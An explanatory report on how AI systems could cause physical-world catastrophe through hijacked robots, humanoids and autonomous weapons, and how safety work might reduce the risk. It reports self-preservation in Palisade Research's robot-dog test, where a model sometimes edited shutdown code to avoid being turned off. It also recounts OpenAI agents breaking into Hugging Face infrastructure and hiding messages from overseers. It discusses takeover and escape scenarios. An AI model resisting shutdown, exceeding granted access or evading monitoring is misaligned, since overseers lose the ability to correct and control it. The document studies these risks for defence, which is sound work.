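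An AI's dependence on people protects them much less against a takeover than against extinction. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (Existential Risk Observatory, 2025) makes this objection using the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and led the Netherlands, a country of nine million, to surrender. The Observatory calculates that control required the deaths of only about 0.01 per cent of the population. That figure leaves out the soldiers killed in four days of fighting before the bombing, and the Germans already had an army in the country. But the Observatory is right that conquerors usually want the population alive and at work. If an AI gained control in this way, it could replace people gradually, and extinction might follow much later.

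Cotra similarly writes in Planned Obsolescence that an AI could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while people still did essential physical work for it. She therefore doesn't think safeguards should wait until AI is self-sufficient. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control. The abilities Axios says they would have to improve include long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown, but not running a power station without human help.

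People would still have some bargaining power if an AI needed their work. Samsung's workers got their pay deal because the company needed them. Workers under an AI's control could also refuse to repair its power lines, but they would have to organise in secret, and they would need the same electricity for water and food. A successful strike would also give the AI a reason to replace them. Samsung's automation plan dates from 2023, and the company says the aim is efficiency and quality, but automation sped up after the strike.

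The replacement test gives different results for these dangers. An AI without maintenance robots could still take control and have people do the work, but it would need the robots, or something equally capable, to outlive humanity. Most of the machines involved would be fairly harmless with different software, as an automated chip factory running an ordinary control program would just make chips.

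None of this restrains an AI that doesn't care whether it survives. Such an AI might have a goal it could complete before the power failed, or it might be following the orders of people who wanted everyone dead. Critch and Tsimerman also consider this second possibility. An AI that couldn't meet RAND's requirement of outlasting its maintainers would still have more trouble killing every isolated survivor of a plague. That limit would matter less if it used gases that went on heating the planet for centuries after the last computer had stopped. An AI could also cause an enormous catastrophe without meeting RAND's standard. If it killed 99 per cent of humanity and then lost power, about 80 million people would still be alive.

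## Robots and autonomous weapons: when the machine matters

In most of the cases so far, people or ordinary computers did the physical part of the work, and a robot would have added little. There is still good reason to worry about the machines themselves, because a robot carries out any command from its control software, while people can refuse to help. If capable robots became common, a hostile AI or a human criminal could use them for work that people might refuse to do.

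### One flaw in many robots

In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, written for RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) set out this worry. They compare the world's robots to the arms and legs of a body, and AI to the brain that may one day instruct them. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any intellectual task a person can. They count driverless cars, delivery drones and crop sprayers as robots, as well as machines in homes and offices.

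An attacker could take over such a robot by replacing its code, as with any computer. Vermeer and colleagues add that an attacker might instead send malicious instructions to the robot's AI without changing its code. Either way, the result resembles what security staff call an insider threat, where a trusted employee turns against the employer. The robot is already inside the building, where people expect to see it.

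Vermeer and colleagues grade the possible effects by who is behind the attack, roughly as follows:

| Attacker | Mildest effect | Worst effect |
|---|---|---|
| One person | Stalking or extortion | One attack with mass casualties |
| Organised group | Threats against its opponents | Several attacks with mass casualties |
| Hostile state | Threats against leaders and their families | General warfare by people, AI and robots together |

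These attackers are all human, but Vermeer and colleagues also say that a misaligned AGI might coordinate the largest attacks. The machines would be as useful to an AGI as to human attackers.

Their main example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Hijacked vehicles and drones would damage the ports' fuel stores, while others blocked the roads and railways to keep help from arriving. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports have a third of the country's container shipping capacity. Repairs might also be slow. If robots had taken over maintenance by then, too few trained people might be left to do the work once nobody trusted the robots.

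An attacker could do much of this with human drivers and pilots, but would have to recruit a lot of them, and any of them could go to the police. Robots that share software remove this difficulty. Suppose a city has 10,000 delivery robots, and an attacker has a one-in-a-thousand chance of gaining control of any given robot. On average, the attacker would get

10,000 × 1/1,000 = 10 robots

If the delivery robots' weaknesses are unrelated, the attacker will nearly always get fairly close to ten of the 10,000, and the chance of getting 30 or more is less than one in a million. The police could probably deal with ten runaway robots in an afternoon. If the robots all share a single flaw, the average is still ten, but the attacker will get either none of them or all 10,000.

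A shared flaw is quite plausible for humanoid robots, because so few companies make them. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), AgiBot and Unitree supplied about three-quarters of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. Both are Chinese, and TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports how completely Chinese companies dominate the market. Vermeer and colleagues worry that China could use this position for spying or sabotage. But a criminal or an AI might find a flaw that the manufacturer had never noticed. (Two models from the same company may run quite different software, so a single flaw would not necessarily reach all of its robots.)

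A robot's body also limits how much harm hostile software can do. Vermeer and colleagues point out that a hacked Roomba vacuum cleaner is much less dangerous than a hacked humanoid. A malicious program that would only be a nuisance in a Roomba might kill somebody if it ran on a humanoid. This difference is hard to explain if all the danger is in the software.

### Humanoids as a foothold

In the paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang describe what they call a simple path to catastrophe. An AI escapes human control and hacks into humanoid robots built for warehouses, factories and homes, which gives it a "physical foothold". It designs several biological weapons, has the robots release them, and then slowly rebuilds the world's infrastructure under its own control.

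They call this sequence straightforward, but that understates the difficulty, because designing and making the weapons would involve all the laboratory work that slows invention down. They also concede that other plans could "rely less on robotics". One of their examples of an attack on infrastructure uses household thermostats, which most owners would not think of as robots. If an intruder made enough of them switch on and off together, the surges in demand could burn out power transformers.

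An AI could carry out the attack without humanoid robots, but they would be much harder to replace afterwards. Once the weapons had killed the people who run power stations, the AI would need machines that could do their work.

### Passing the butter

Engineers often divide a robot's software into two layers. A language model plans what to do, and a separate controller turns each step into joint movements. The controller is often a vision-language-action model, which produces motions from camera images and an instruction.

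*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested the planning layer alone. It comes from Andon Labs, the company behind Luna's shop. The robot was a small wheeled machine with a camera and a laser scanner, simple enough to need no separate controller. The language model's overall job was to bring somebody the butter, and it chose from commands such as driving forward, turning, taking a photograph, going to a point on a map and sending a message.

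Six models attempted six tasks, five times each. Three people who had never seen the building or the tasks controlled the same robot with the same commands through a web page.

| Task | Best result by any model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the customer has moved, and ask where | 0% | 100% |
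| Wait until the customer confirms taking the butter | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 60% | 100% |
| Do the whole delivery within 15 minutes | 40% | 100% |

The best model overall, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 40 per cent of its attempts, while the people averaged 95 per cent. Even a hypothetical model that matched the best model's result on each task would have averaged only 50 per cent. Sharrock and colleagues attributed Claude Opus 4.1's 60 per cent at route planning to luck, because the robot sometimes drifted around the corner by accident after several failed attempts to drive through walls.

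Some failures were social, as when Grok 4 sent the robot back to its charger six seconds after announcing that the butter had arrived. Others were physical. One model drove the robot off the edge of some stairs while moving closer to photograph them for a warning to people. With five attempts per task, the exact percentages are imprecise, but the gap between the models and the people is too large to be chance.

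These models are from 2025. The newer results come mainly from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its models are improving but has also published many of their failures.

### Fetching a ball

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a day in August 2025 when eight of the company's staff, none of them robotics experts, tried to make robot dogs fetch beach balls. They worked in two teams of four, only one of which could use Claude. The teams had to connect a computer to the dog, read its sensors, write a program to steer it, and make it fetch the ball without human control. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither team got its dog to fetch the ball by itself.

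This was one experiment with two small teams, and the organisers gave the team without Claude a hint after watching it struggle to connect. The team with Claude told its robot dog to walk at a metre per second for five seconds, forgetting that the other team's table was less than five metres away. The dog headed towards that team until an organiser grabbed it and switched it off. No AI had planned this, and the accident shows that a moving machine can be dangerous because of a mistake in arithmetic.

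Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (*Project Fetch*, 2026) gave most of the same work to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands.

| Who did the work | Time for the four tasks that both teams had completed |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

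Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It got the robot dog behind the ball but pushed too clumsily to bring it back. Another researcher, with more robotics experience than the volunteers, programmed the fetch successfully. The model was much faster than the volunteers at the parts of the job that resemble ordinary programming, such as finding the right way to connect to a sensor. An AI that had broken into an unfamiliar robot would also have to work out how to connect to its sensors, and this may no longer delay it for long.

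### Joints and controllers

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider set of tests that show how much a robot's performance depends on its controller. Language models controlled several robot bodies, mostly in simulation. No model ever got a humanoid lying on the ground to stand up, although newer models were better at keeping it balanced if it started upright. In a simulated kitchen, the models had to move a robotic arm's gripper themselves to complete jobs such as putting a plate on the stove. The best model succeeded 5.5 per cent of the time, and several never succeeded.

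Language models can't control a robot's legs directly, partly because they respond too slowly. Berman and colleagues estimate that a walking robot needs a new command about 83 times a second, while a language model takes between 2.5 and 5 seconds to produce one. They paused the simulation while the models generated commands, but a real robot can't be paused in the middle of a fall.

The success rate was much higher when the arm had its own trained controller and the language model only supervised it. But every model made the controller worse on the standard tasks, because the model overrode movements that would have worked. The strongest models helped a little on three new tasks that the controller could not do alone. Simple aids also helped. On a set of ten direct-control tasks, a pointer that showed what lay under it and how far away it was raised the success rate of the model Mythos Preview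 from 6 to 32 per cent.

The models also tried to steer a real robot dog, but none could guide it once around the office corridors. One detected a small rubbish bin ahead but classed it as out of the way, so the dog walked into it and dragged it along with one leg. Another steered the dog towards a glass door because it had detected the target's reflection there.

An AI that breaks into a robot would usually find that the manufacturer had already installed a trained controller, so it would not need to work out how to make the robot stand. Berman and colleagues therefore warn that tests of a language model by itself will understate what it can do with a robot. For now, a hijacked humanoid would walk well, but the AI directing it would get lost.

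### The dog and the red button

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a test of whether a language model controlling a robot would let people turn the robot off. The model had to patrol a room with a robot dog, and a big red button in the room was marked as the dog's off switch. When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes interfered, for example by changing the code that handled the shutdown. This happened in 3 of 10 trials with the real dog and in 52 of 100 simulated trials. With only ten real trials, the true rate for the real dog could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

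In simulation, the model resisted shutdown less often when it was explicitly told to allow it, but it still sometimes resisted. It may have treated the button only as an obstacle to finishing its patrol, and the test doesn't show that it valued its own survival. Either explanation would be a problem for someone trying to stop a larger robot.

In Palisade Research's example of resistance, the model edited a program without using the robot dog's legs. Palisade Research had already seen models resist shutdown in tests without a robot. The robot mostly gave people another way to stop the model, because they could still pick the dog up, as Anthropic's organiser did. That would not work with a driverless lorry, or with 10,000 robots at once.

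### How many humanoids there are and what they do

Market researchers disagree about how many humanoids companies are selling. The International Federation of Robotics, which counts only those sold for industrial and professional use, puts 2025 sales at 7,000, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives more than twice that number for the same year. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) reports an estimate by Smart Analytics Global for early 2026, and udn's *IDC上半年全球人形機器人出貨量近2.5萬台* reports IDC's estimate of nearly 25,000 shipments in the first half of the year. The newest figure is Counterpoint's count of more than 16,000 shipments in the third quarter of 2026, reported in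 December by the Chinese news site IT Home in *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026).

| Period | Who counted | Humanoids |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | International Federation of Robotics | about 7,000 |
| 2025 | Counterpoint | 16,000 |
| January to June 2026 | Smart Analytics Global | about 19,100 |
| January to June 2026 | Counterpoint | over 22,000 |
| January to June 2026 | IDC | nearly 25,000 |
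| July to September 2026 | Counterpoint | over 16,000 |

All the counts for 2026 show very fast growth. In April, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecast that shipments would exceed 510,000 a year by 2030, and the company has since raised the forecast to over 750,000.

Most of these robots don't yet do work that a hostile AI would find useful. According to Counterpoint Research, more than 60 per cent of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for performances, research and the production of training data. Another 19 per cent were for guiding and serving customers, 13 per cent for manufacturing and 5 per cent for warehouses and logistics. TechNode puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70 per cent. The figures are compatible only if "commercial" includes many paid performances.

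In the third quarter, most of the growth came from parks, shops and other public places. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in one company's theme parks by the end of the year. According to IT Home, Counterpoint analyst Ethan Qi says factory and warehouse uses are still at the proof-of-concept stage and expects clearer growth in early 2027. Susanne Bieller, secretary general of the International Federation of Robotics, told The Straits Times carmakers are testing humanoids in ones and tens.

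In the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), AgiBot claims that its robots separate good products from faulty ones on a production line with 100 per cent success. The first workstation took about four months to set up, and later copies took one to two weeks. If the claim is right, the robots are very good at one task in a place engineers have prepared for them. Someone who hijacked one could not expect the same success at a different task in an unfamiliar place, such as opening a stranger's front door.

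By Counterpoint's figures, factories and warehouses received about 4,000 humanoids in those six months. The Robot Report's *5 million robots are now at work in factories worldwide* (2026) puts the total number of factory robots far higher, but most of them are arms bolted to the floor. A hijacker could use one to injure a worker or ruin a batch of car doors, but could not send it to a port. Vermeer and colleagues counted mobile robots, autonomous vehicles and drones in their own total. For the next few years, the danger RAND describes depends more on those machines than on humanoids.

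### Whether software or hardware holds robots back

Ajeya Cotra blames poor software for most of what robots can't do, while Timothy B. Lee puts more of the blame on clumsy hands and frequent repairs. Two tests help to separate these causes, because people and programs controlled the same robot. In both, the hardware was good enough for the task but the software wasn't. In Andon Labs' test, people scored 95 per cent and the best model scored 40. In Anthropic's, people could nudge the ball home with a handheld controller, but their programs could not.

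Neither robot had hands, however. Sharrock and colleagues chose a body that needed no delicate movement, and pushing a beach ball takes little precision. These results therefore provide little evidence about a job like tightening a corroded bolt, where Lee would expect a human operator to struggle too, because the operator can't feel what the robot's fingers touch.

There is also a dispute about which software is lacking. Sharrock and colleagues argue that the controller currently limits demonstrations such as folding clothes and emptying dishwashers. They point out that the robot company Figure uses a small language model for planning and apparently doesn't need a better one. In the simulated kitchen, adding a far more capable planner to the trained controller made the arm less successful at familiar jobs, which supports their view. But the planner matters a great deal in unfamiliar places,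 since even a perfect controller would not have corrected Grok's failure to wait for the customer.

Extra training on robotics may not fix the planner quickly. Google trained Gemini ER 1.5 specially to reason about physical tasks, but it scored 27 per cent at passing the butter, below the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini ER 1.5 may have started from a smaller model, so the comparison isn't quite fair. It is also hard to tell how fast controllers are improving. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, in the robotics newsletter itcanthink, the field has many tests but few up-to-date rankings.

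Whether hardware or software limits robots affects how much warning people would get. If robots need better hands and motors, the danger can grow only as fast as factories build new machines, which anybody can count. If they need better software, an update installed by the owner or an intruder could make tens of thousands of existing robots much more capable overnight. The evidence so far suggests that software limits how well robots move around and find things, while hardware remains a likely obstacle to skilled work with the hands. An attacker who wants to block a road needs robots that can move around and find things, even if they can't do skilled work with their hands.

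### A simple program with an explosive

A weapon is autonomous if it selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. The software can be very simple. Israel's Harpy, a small unmanned aircraft dating from the 1990s, circles over an area until it detects a radar transmitter, then dives into it and explodes. The Harpy's program can't persuade anyone, earn money or make a plan, and on a laptop with an aerial it would only detect radar. It is dangerous because it controls an aircraft full of explosive.

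This is a real counterexample to the claim that the danger of AI lies in the software. Stuart Russell, who is better known for warning about misaligned AI, has made it one of his main concerns. He argues that autonomous weapons could become cheap weapons of mass destruction, because the number an attacker can use no longer depends on the number of people available to control them. The point can be put as a formula. The number of drones in the air at once is

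N = the smaller of B/c and p × k

where B is the attacker's budget, c is the price of a drone, p is the number of pilots, and k is how many drones each pilot can control. Suppose drones cost $1,000 each, and a group has $10 million and 50 pilots. It can afford 10,000 drones, but if each pilot can fly only one at a time, it can use just 50 of them at once. If each drone finds its own targets, k becomes so large that money is the only limit, and the group can launch all 10,000.

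Autonomous weapons can be dangerous without an AI that is smarter than people. In 2017 Russell appeared in *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones recognise and kill chosen victims, and he told viewers that the technologies already existed separately. He made it with the Future of Life Institute, which also published the claim that a misaligned AI needs "merely an internet connection". The two warnings are consistent because the second is about an AI capable enough to find its own tools, while the drones in the film need very little AI.

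Russell's scenario has practical obstacles. A group that bought 10,000 drones and explosives for them would be hard to overlook, and it would also have to charge all the drones. Nets, guns and bad weather stop small drones whether a person or software is steering. But jamming the radio link between drone and pilot, one of the most common defences, doesn't work against a drone that doesn't need the link. Armies therefore have a strong motive to add autonomy even if they have no interest in mass killing.

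### What happened in Libya

The best-known report of an autonomous weapon in battle comes from a United Nations panel of experts on Libya. In March 2021 the panel reported that government forces had used several kinds of drone the previous year to pursue Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. The drones included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. According to the panel, the government's side had weapons that could attack without a data connection to an operator.

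The panel's account doesn't establish that a Kargu-2 chose its own target on that occasion, or that one killed anybody, although newspapers reported the incident as perhaps the first time a robot had hunted people down on its own. The manufacturer has said that the drone can't attack unless an operator presses a button.

If the drones did operate alone, their software decided only which vehicle or soldier to hit. People bought the drones, carried them to the front and decided whom to fight, and explosives did the damage. The same forces also had larger drones with human pilots, which could have done the same job.

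The uncertainty is likely to recur, because someone examining a drone's wreckage can identify the motor and the explosive but may be unable to tell whether a person picked the target.

### The talks in Geneva

Autonomous weapons are hard to ban. Governments have been discussing them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts blinding lasers and some land mines. They asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for binding rules by the end of that year. Decisions under the convention need consensus, so a single government can block one, and any new protocol would bind only the countries that ratified it. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force.

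In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold further talks on autonomous weapons, with Russia among the three against. But a General Assembly vote can't oblige a country to give up a weapon, and the countries with the most advanced drones have the most to lose from a ban.

Even willing governments would find such a ban hard to verify. Inspectors could count drones, as they have counted missiles, but a drone that needs a pilot and one that doesn't may differ only in their software. Vermeer and colleagues, whose study excludes states' own military robots, expect restrictions on civilian robots to run into problems familiar from this debate, such as manufacturers following the exact wording of a ban while defeating its purpose. An army could similarly promise to keep a human pilot for every drone, then install software that flies them without pilots when a war starts.

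### The same test, different answers

The replacement test gives a range of answers for robots and weapons:

| Tool and its software | Same harm without the tool? | Dangerous with other software? |
|---|---|---|
| A humanoid that a capable AI has hijacked | Often, through people or other machines | Slightly, as a heavy object that moves |
| A driverless lorry that a capable AI has hijacked | Often, but perhaps more slowly | Yes, as any lorry is with a bad driver |
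| One drone with a simple targeting program | No | Yes, with a pilot |
| 10,000 such drones | No | Yes, but only as many as there are pilots |

The answers to the first question differ because only some software can look for a substitute when it loses a machine. A capable AI without its humanoids could try to bribe people, tamper with thermostats or hire a van, whereas a targeting program without its drone would do nothing, because it only matches a signal or a picture. The argument that the danger lies in the software therefore applies to general systems that can plan, and hardly at all to narrow ones.

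How much the machine matters depends on its purpose. A drone designed to kill remains dangerous under almost any program, while a humanoid that guides visitors around a theme park becomes a serious threat only under unusual software. A lorry is in between, because the weight and speed that make it useful also make it dangerous.

The danger of Russell's swarm comes from both the hardware and the software. Each drone's explosive can kill no matter who controls it, but without the targeting program most of the 10,000 drones would go unused. The software therefore determines how many people one attacker can kill in a day.

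Hendrycks and colleagues expect armies to give AI systems more and more authority, because a force without them would lose to one that had them. If a general system that could plan for itself ever commanded a swarm of drones, it would control them without anyone having to hijack them. If it lost the drones, it could still look for other ways to carry out its plans. Replacing the AI would not remove the danger either, because someone else could still get control of the drones.

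## What this means for safety work

A government with a fixed budget for AI safety could try to make AI systems less likely to attempt harm, limit what they can reach, or protect the laboratories, power stations and robots they might use. The choice depends more on how the steps of a harmful plan fit together than on where the danger originates. People fight malaria with bed nets, for example, which block mosquitoes rather than attack the parasite that causes the disease.

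### A model with invented numbers

Suppose there is a 0.1 probability that a misaligned AI attempts a catastrophe. It has four channels, such as persuasion, payment, hacking and robots. Each would succeed with probability 0.2, independently of the others, and one success is enough. These figures only illustrate the structure, since nobody has measured the real ones. All four channels fail with probability 0.8⁴, so the total risk is

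0.1 × (1 − 0.8⁴) ≈ 0.059

Closing one channel completely lowers this only to 0.049, because the AI still has three others. Halving the chance of an attempt lowers it to 0.030.

Now suppose every route needs a further step, such as obtaining one particular material, and the AI manages this with probability 0.3. The total is then 0.018. A safeguard that cuts the 0.3 to 0.1 lowers the total to 0.006.

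| Safeguard | Risk without a shared step | Risk with a shared step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.059 | 0.018 |
| Close one channel | 0.049 | 0.015 |
| Halve the chance of an attempt | 0.030 | 0.009 |
| Cut the shared step from 0.3 to 0.1 | | 0.006 |

The last row looks best partly because it cuts a probability to a third, while the row above only halves one. Cutting the chance of an attempt to a third would also give 0.006. Every route requires an attempt, so work on an AI's goals reduces the risk from all of them, just as work on a shared physical step does.

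Safety engineers draw such structures as fault trees, in which an AND gate joins events that must all happen and an OR gate joins alternatives. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) discusses how to adapt fault trees to advanced AI. Analysts search a fault tree for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the accident. The model with the extra step has four, each containing the attempt, the extra step and a different channel.

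Each channel closed also lowers the risk by more than the one before. Without the shared step, closing the first channel lowers the risk by 0.010 and closing the fourth lowers it by 0.020. A programme that runs out of money after closing one channel therefore gets only the smallest reduction.

The model leaves out how hard each change would be. A new rule about payments might close a channel, while halving the chance of an attempt might take a discovery that nobody knows how to make. It would also be hard to confirm that the chance had halved, whereas a government can check a channel by sending test orders to a laboratory and counting how many get through. The model's structure is uncertain too. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that experts disagree about both how catastrophic scenarios fit together and what numbers to put in them, and that most work on them is still qualitative.

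### What independence hides

If the four channels shared a weakness, such as the need for long preparation in secret, they might succeed or fail together. The total risk would then be 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.020, and closing one channel would not reduce it.

An AI might also adapt. If it loses one channel, it can put more time and money into the rest. Suppose this raises the chance of success in each of the remaining three from 0.2 to 0.25. The total is then

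0.1 × (1 − 0.75³) ≈ 0.058

which is almost exactly what it was before anyone closed anything. OpenAI's agents behaved somewhat like this when they built a second message board after losing the first.

A shared weakness makes an attacker's routes less dangerous than independent routes would be, but it makes a defender's safeguards much less reliable. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten, where a disaster requires all ten to fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. If the safeguards always fail together, the chance is one in ten, and nine of them add no protection.

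Adding a different kind of check is more useful than adding another of the same kind. Two AI reviewers that run on the same model might approve the same bad plan for the same reason. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest that actions with larger possible consequences should need stronger authorisation, from checks that share fewer ways of failing. For example, a company might pair an AI reviewer with a spending limit at the bank, which would block a payment over the limit however convincing the argument for it.

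The chance of an attempt, put at 0.1, also depends on which channels are open. An AI that expected to fail might not try, so closing channels could lower that chance too. Or it might wait until it was more capable. A safeguard would then only delay the attempt, and a year without an attempt would be poor evidence that the danger had gone.

### Working on the software first

One school of thought holds that safety work should focus first on an AI's goals and capabilities. Its proponents argue that sufficiently capable systems will find ways to gain power, so people can't rely on withholding it. They think changing an AI's goals protects against every plan the system might make, including plans its developers never imagined. On this view, a heating program whose goal is to keep its tenants warm can be trusted with an email account.

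OpenAI's figures after the Hugging Face break-in give this position some support because different instructions and surrounding software reportedly made the models far less likely to break into infrastructure. No list of closed channels would have included a store of software packages that agents were using to leave each other messages.

Verification is a problem for this position. According to Bengio and colleagues, models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability might go undetected until after release. Dung and Mai compared seven methods of making AI safe with seven conditions under which methods fail, and tentatively found that many of the methods would fail under the same conditions. One such condition is that developers are unwilling to accept the "safety tax", the performance or money they give up for safety. For example, building only AI as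 weak as that of 2010 would be very safe, but hardly anyone would agree to it.

Fixing AI software protects people only from the systems that have been fixed. A criminal can still misuse an obedient model by making requests that look innocent. *AI as Normal Technology*, written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of phishing, where an attacker sends a deceptive email to steal a password. The attacker might ask a model to summarise somebody's public profile and then write a friendly email. Neither request is harmful, and the model has no information about how the attacker will use the answers.

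Removing a dangerous capability would guard against both criminals and misaligned systems, but defenders often need the same capability. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point about software that finds security flaws, which helps owners repair their systems but also helps intruders get in. Hugging Face's investigators had to switch models because safety filters blocked their work.

Restrictions on who can build or obtain capable models may not work for long either. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, estimate that freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. They contrast this with nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium that is hard to get. If they are right, restrictions mainly give defenders a few months to prepare, which could still be valuable if defenders use the time.

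### Limiting what systems can reach

Narayanan and Kapoor would focus safety work on access and power. They think power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, matters much more than intelligence. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing, but think people can prevent capable systems from gaining enough power to cause a catastrophe.

Methods for limiting the harm an AI system can do come mostly from ordinary engineering. A fail-safe puts a system into a harmless state when something goes wrong, and a circuit breaker stops it when a measurement passes a limit. Designers can also make actions reversible. Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the access it needs for its job. A heating program, for example, might be allowed to set the valve anywhere between 17 and 22 degrees and do nothing else. It could then waste some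 money, but it couldn't make the rooms dangerously cold, whatever its goals were.

That last point is the main attraction. A tight limit works against a misaligned system, a hijacked one and one that has simply made a mistake, and nobody has to know which it is. A limit can also affect every channel at once. If restrictions halved the chance of success in all four channels of the model, the total risk would fall to

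0.1 × (1 − 0.9⁴) ≈ 0.034

which is nearly as good as halving the chance of an attempt.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action an AI takes, because either the person would start approving actions without checking them or the company would lose business to competitors that skipped the approvals. They prefer audits, automatic monitoring and human intervention when something looks wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly recommends that an agent's permissions cover only its current task and change as the task does. Under its proposals, developers would build the checks, companies using the agents would decide which actions need fresh approval, and cloud providers would supply isolated environments for running the agents.

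*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports that least privilege is rarely achieved in practice, and that agents often choose a tool with more access even when a more limited one would do the task. The pressure to give agents more access is partly commercial, as it was when Andon Labs let Luna spend money without asking.

Permissions that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. For this reason, Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, considers least privilege insufficient for agents. Suppose one agent can read tenants' bank details but can't send email, and another can send email but can't see the details. If both can use the same notes file, the first can write the details there for the second to send. Parisel proposes mapping which agents can influence which others through shared files or messages, and limiting the agents' autonomy accordingly.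 Such a map might have drawn attention to OpenAI's package store.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to extend access gradually, as systems prove themselves in less important jobs. An organisation would stop using a robot that stole paperclips because somebody had asked for them quickly, long before putting it in charge of a factory. This is reassuring about clumsy systems, but a system that behaved well until it had enough power would pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help people detect it. The break-in at Hugging Face is a different problem for their argument, because nobody had granted the agents the access they used.

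"AI as Normal Technology" also predicts that AI won't do much better than trained people at persuading people to act against their own interests. The trials against debating champions and canvassers didn't really test this. If the prediction is wrong, any limit on AI that depends on a human guard becomes weaker.

Some critics reject the view that AI is a normal technology. In the newsletter essay *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that gradual early effects don't show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies, but thinks that view's policy conclusions may still be correct. That seems reasonable, because someone who expects AI to be very abnormal has even more reason to restrict what it can reach, though they should be less confident that the restrictions will hold.

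### Securing the points that many routes share

Anyone making a pathogen needs biological material, no matter who planned it or why, so companies that make DNA to order are a good place to intervene. To screen an order, a company compares the requested sequence with a database of dangerous ones, checks who the customer is, and sends doubtful cases to a specialist. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening, along with tracking access to dangerous materials, because it helps whether or not AI was involved in the plan.

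A laboratory that screens its orders can refuse a dangerous one whether it comes from any developer's AI model or from a human terrorist. Training one developer's model to have good goals doesn't protect against other developers' models or terrorists. Screening also doesn't require anyone to understand the AI.

Screening DNA orders works only if nearly every supplier takes part, however, and much of it is voluntary. Suppose nine companies out of ten catch every dangerous order and the tenth doesn't screen. A customer who chose a company at random would be caught 90 per cent of the time, but one who could identify the tenth company would never be caught. An AI that can send thousands of enquiries would be good at identifying it. Laboratories that own machines for making DNA may not need to order it at all.

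AI can also make dangerous orders harder to recognise. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins could get past several screening programs. After updates, the programs caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. The makers of the programs will have to keep updating them as design tools improve.

Industrial control is a less convenient shared point to defend. Separating a plant's controls from its office network and keeping manual switches would protect against criminals, foreign governments and AI. But thousands of plants have different owners and equipment, and securing one does not protect the others. In the model, this is closer to closing part of one channel than to cutting the shared step.

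Kapoor and Narayanan call restrictions on AI models brittle because the restrictions rely on a single chokepoint. Screening by DNA suppliers could be criticised for the same reason, but they want it to be one defence among many, including better hospital cybersecurity, early warning systems and rewards for people who report software flaws. Putting all of these in place would be much harder than issuing a single order to a few AI companies. They admit that it would demand a lot of the American government, which would have to pass laws, find money and get its agencies to cooperate.

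A more basic objection is that no single physical safeguard would block every way an AI could cause harm. Screening DNA wouldn't stop a system that wanted to influence an election or mislead its auditors. Controlling computing hardware comes closest, because every copy of an AI needs hardware to run on. Access to large numbers of chips may therefore be the most useful physical thing to control, though people already own a great many of them.

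### What the developers' frameworks track

AI developers mostly work on the first two positions. Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. These describe which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does if one appears. Most of the commitments are voluntary. The lists below come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (revised April 2025), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (rewritten February 2026), and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version).

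| Developer | Main capabilities and risks it tracks |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves AI |
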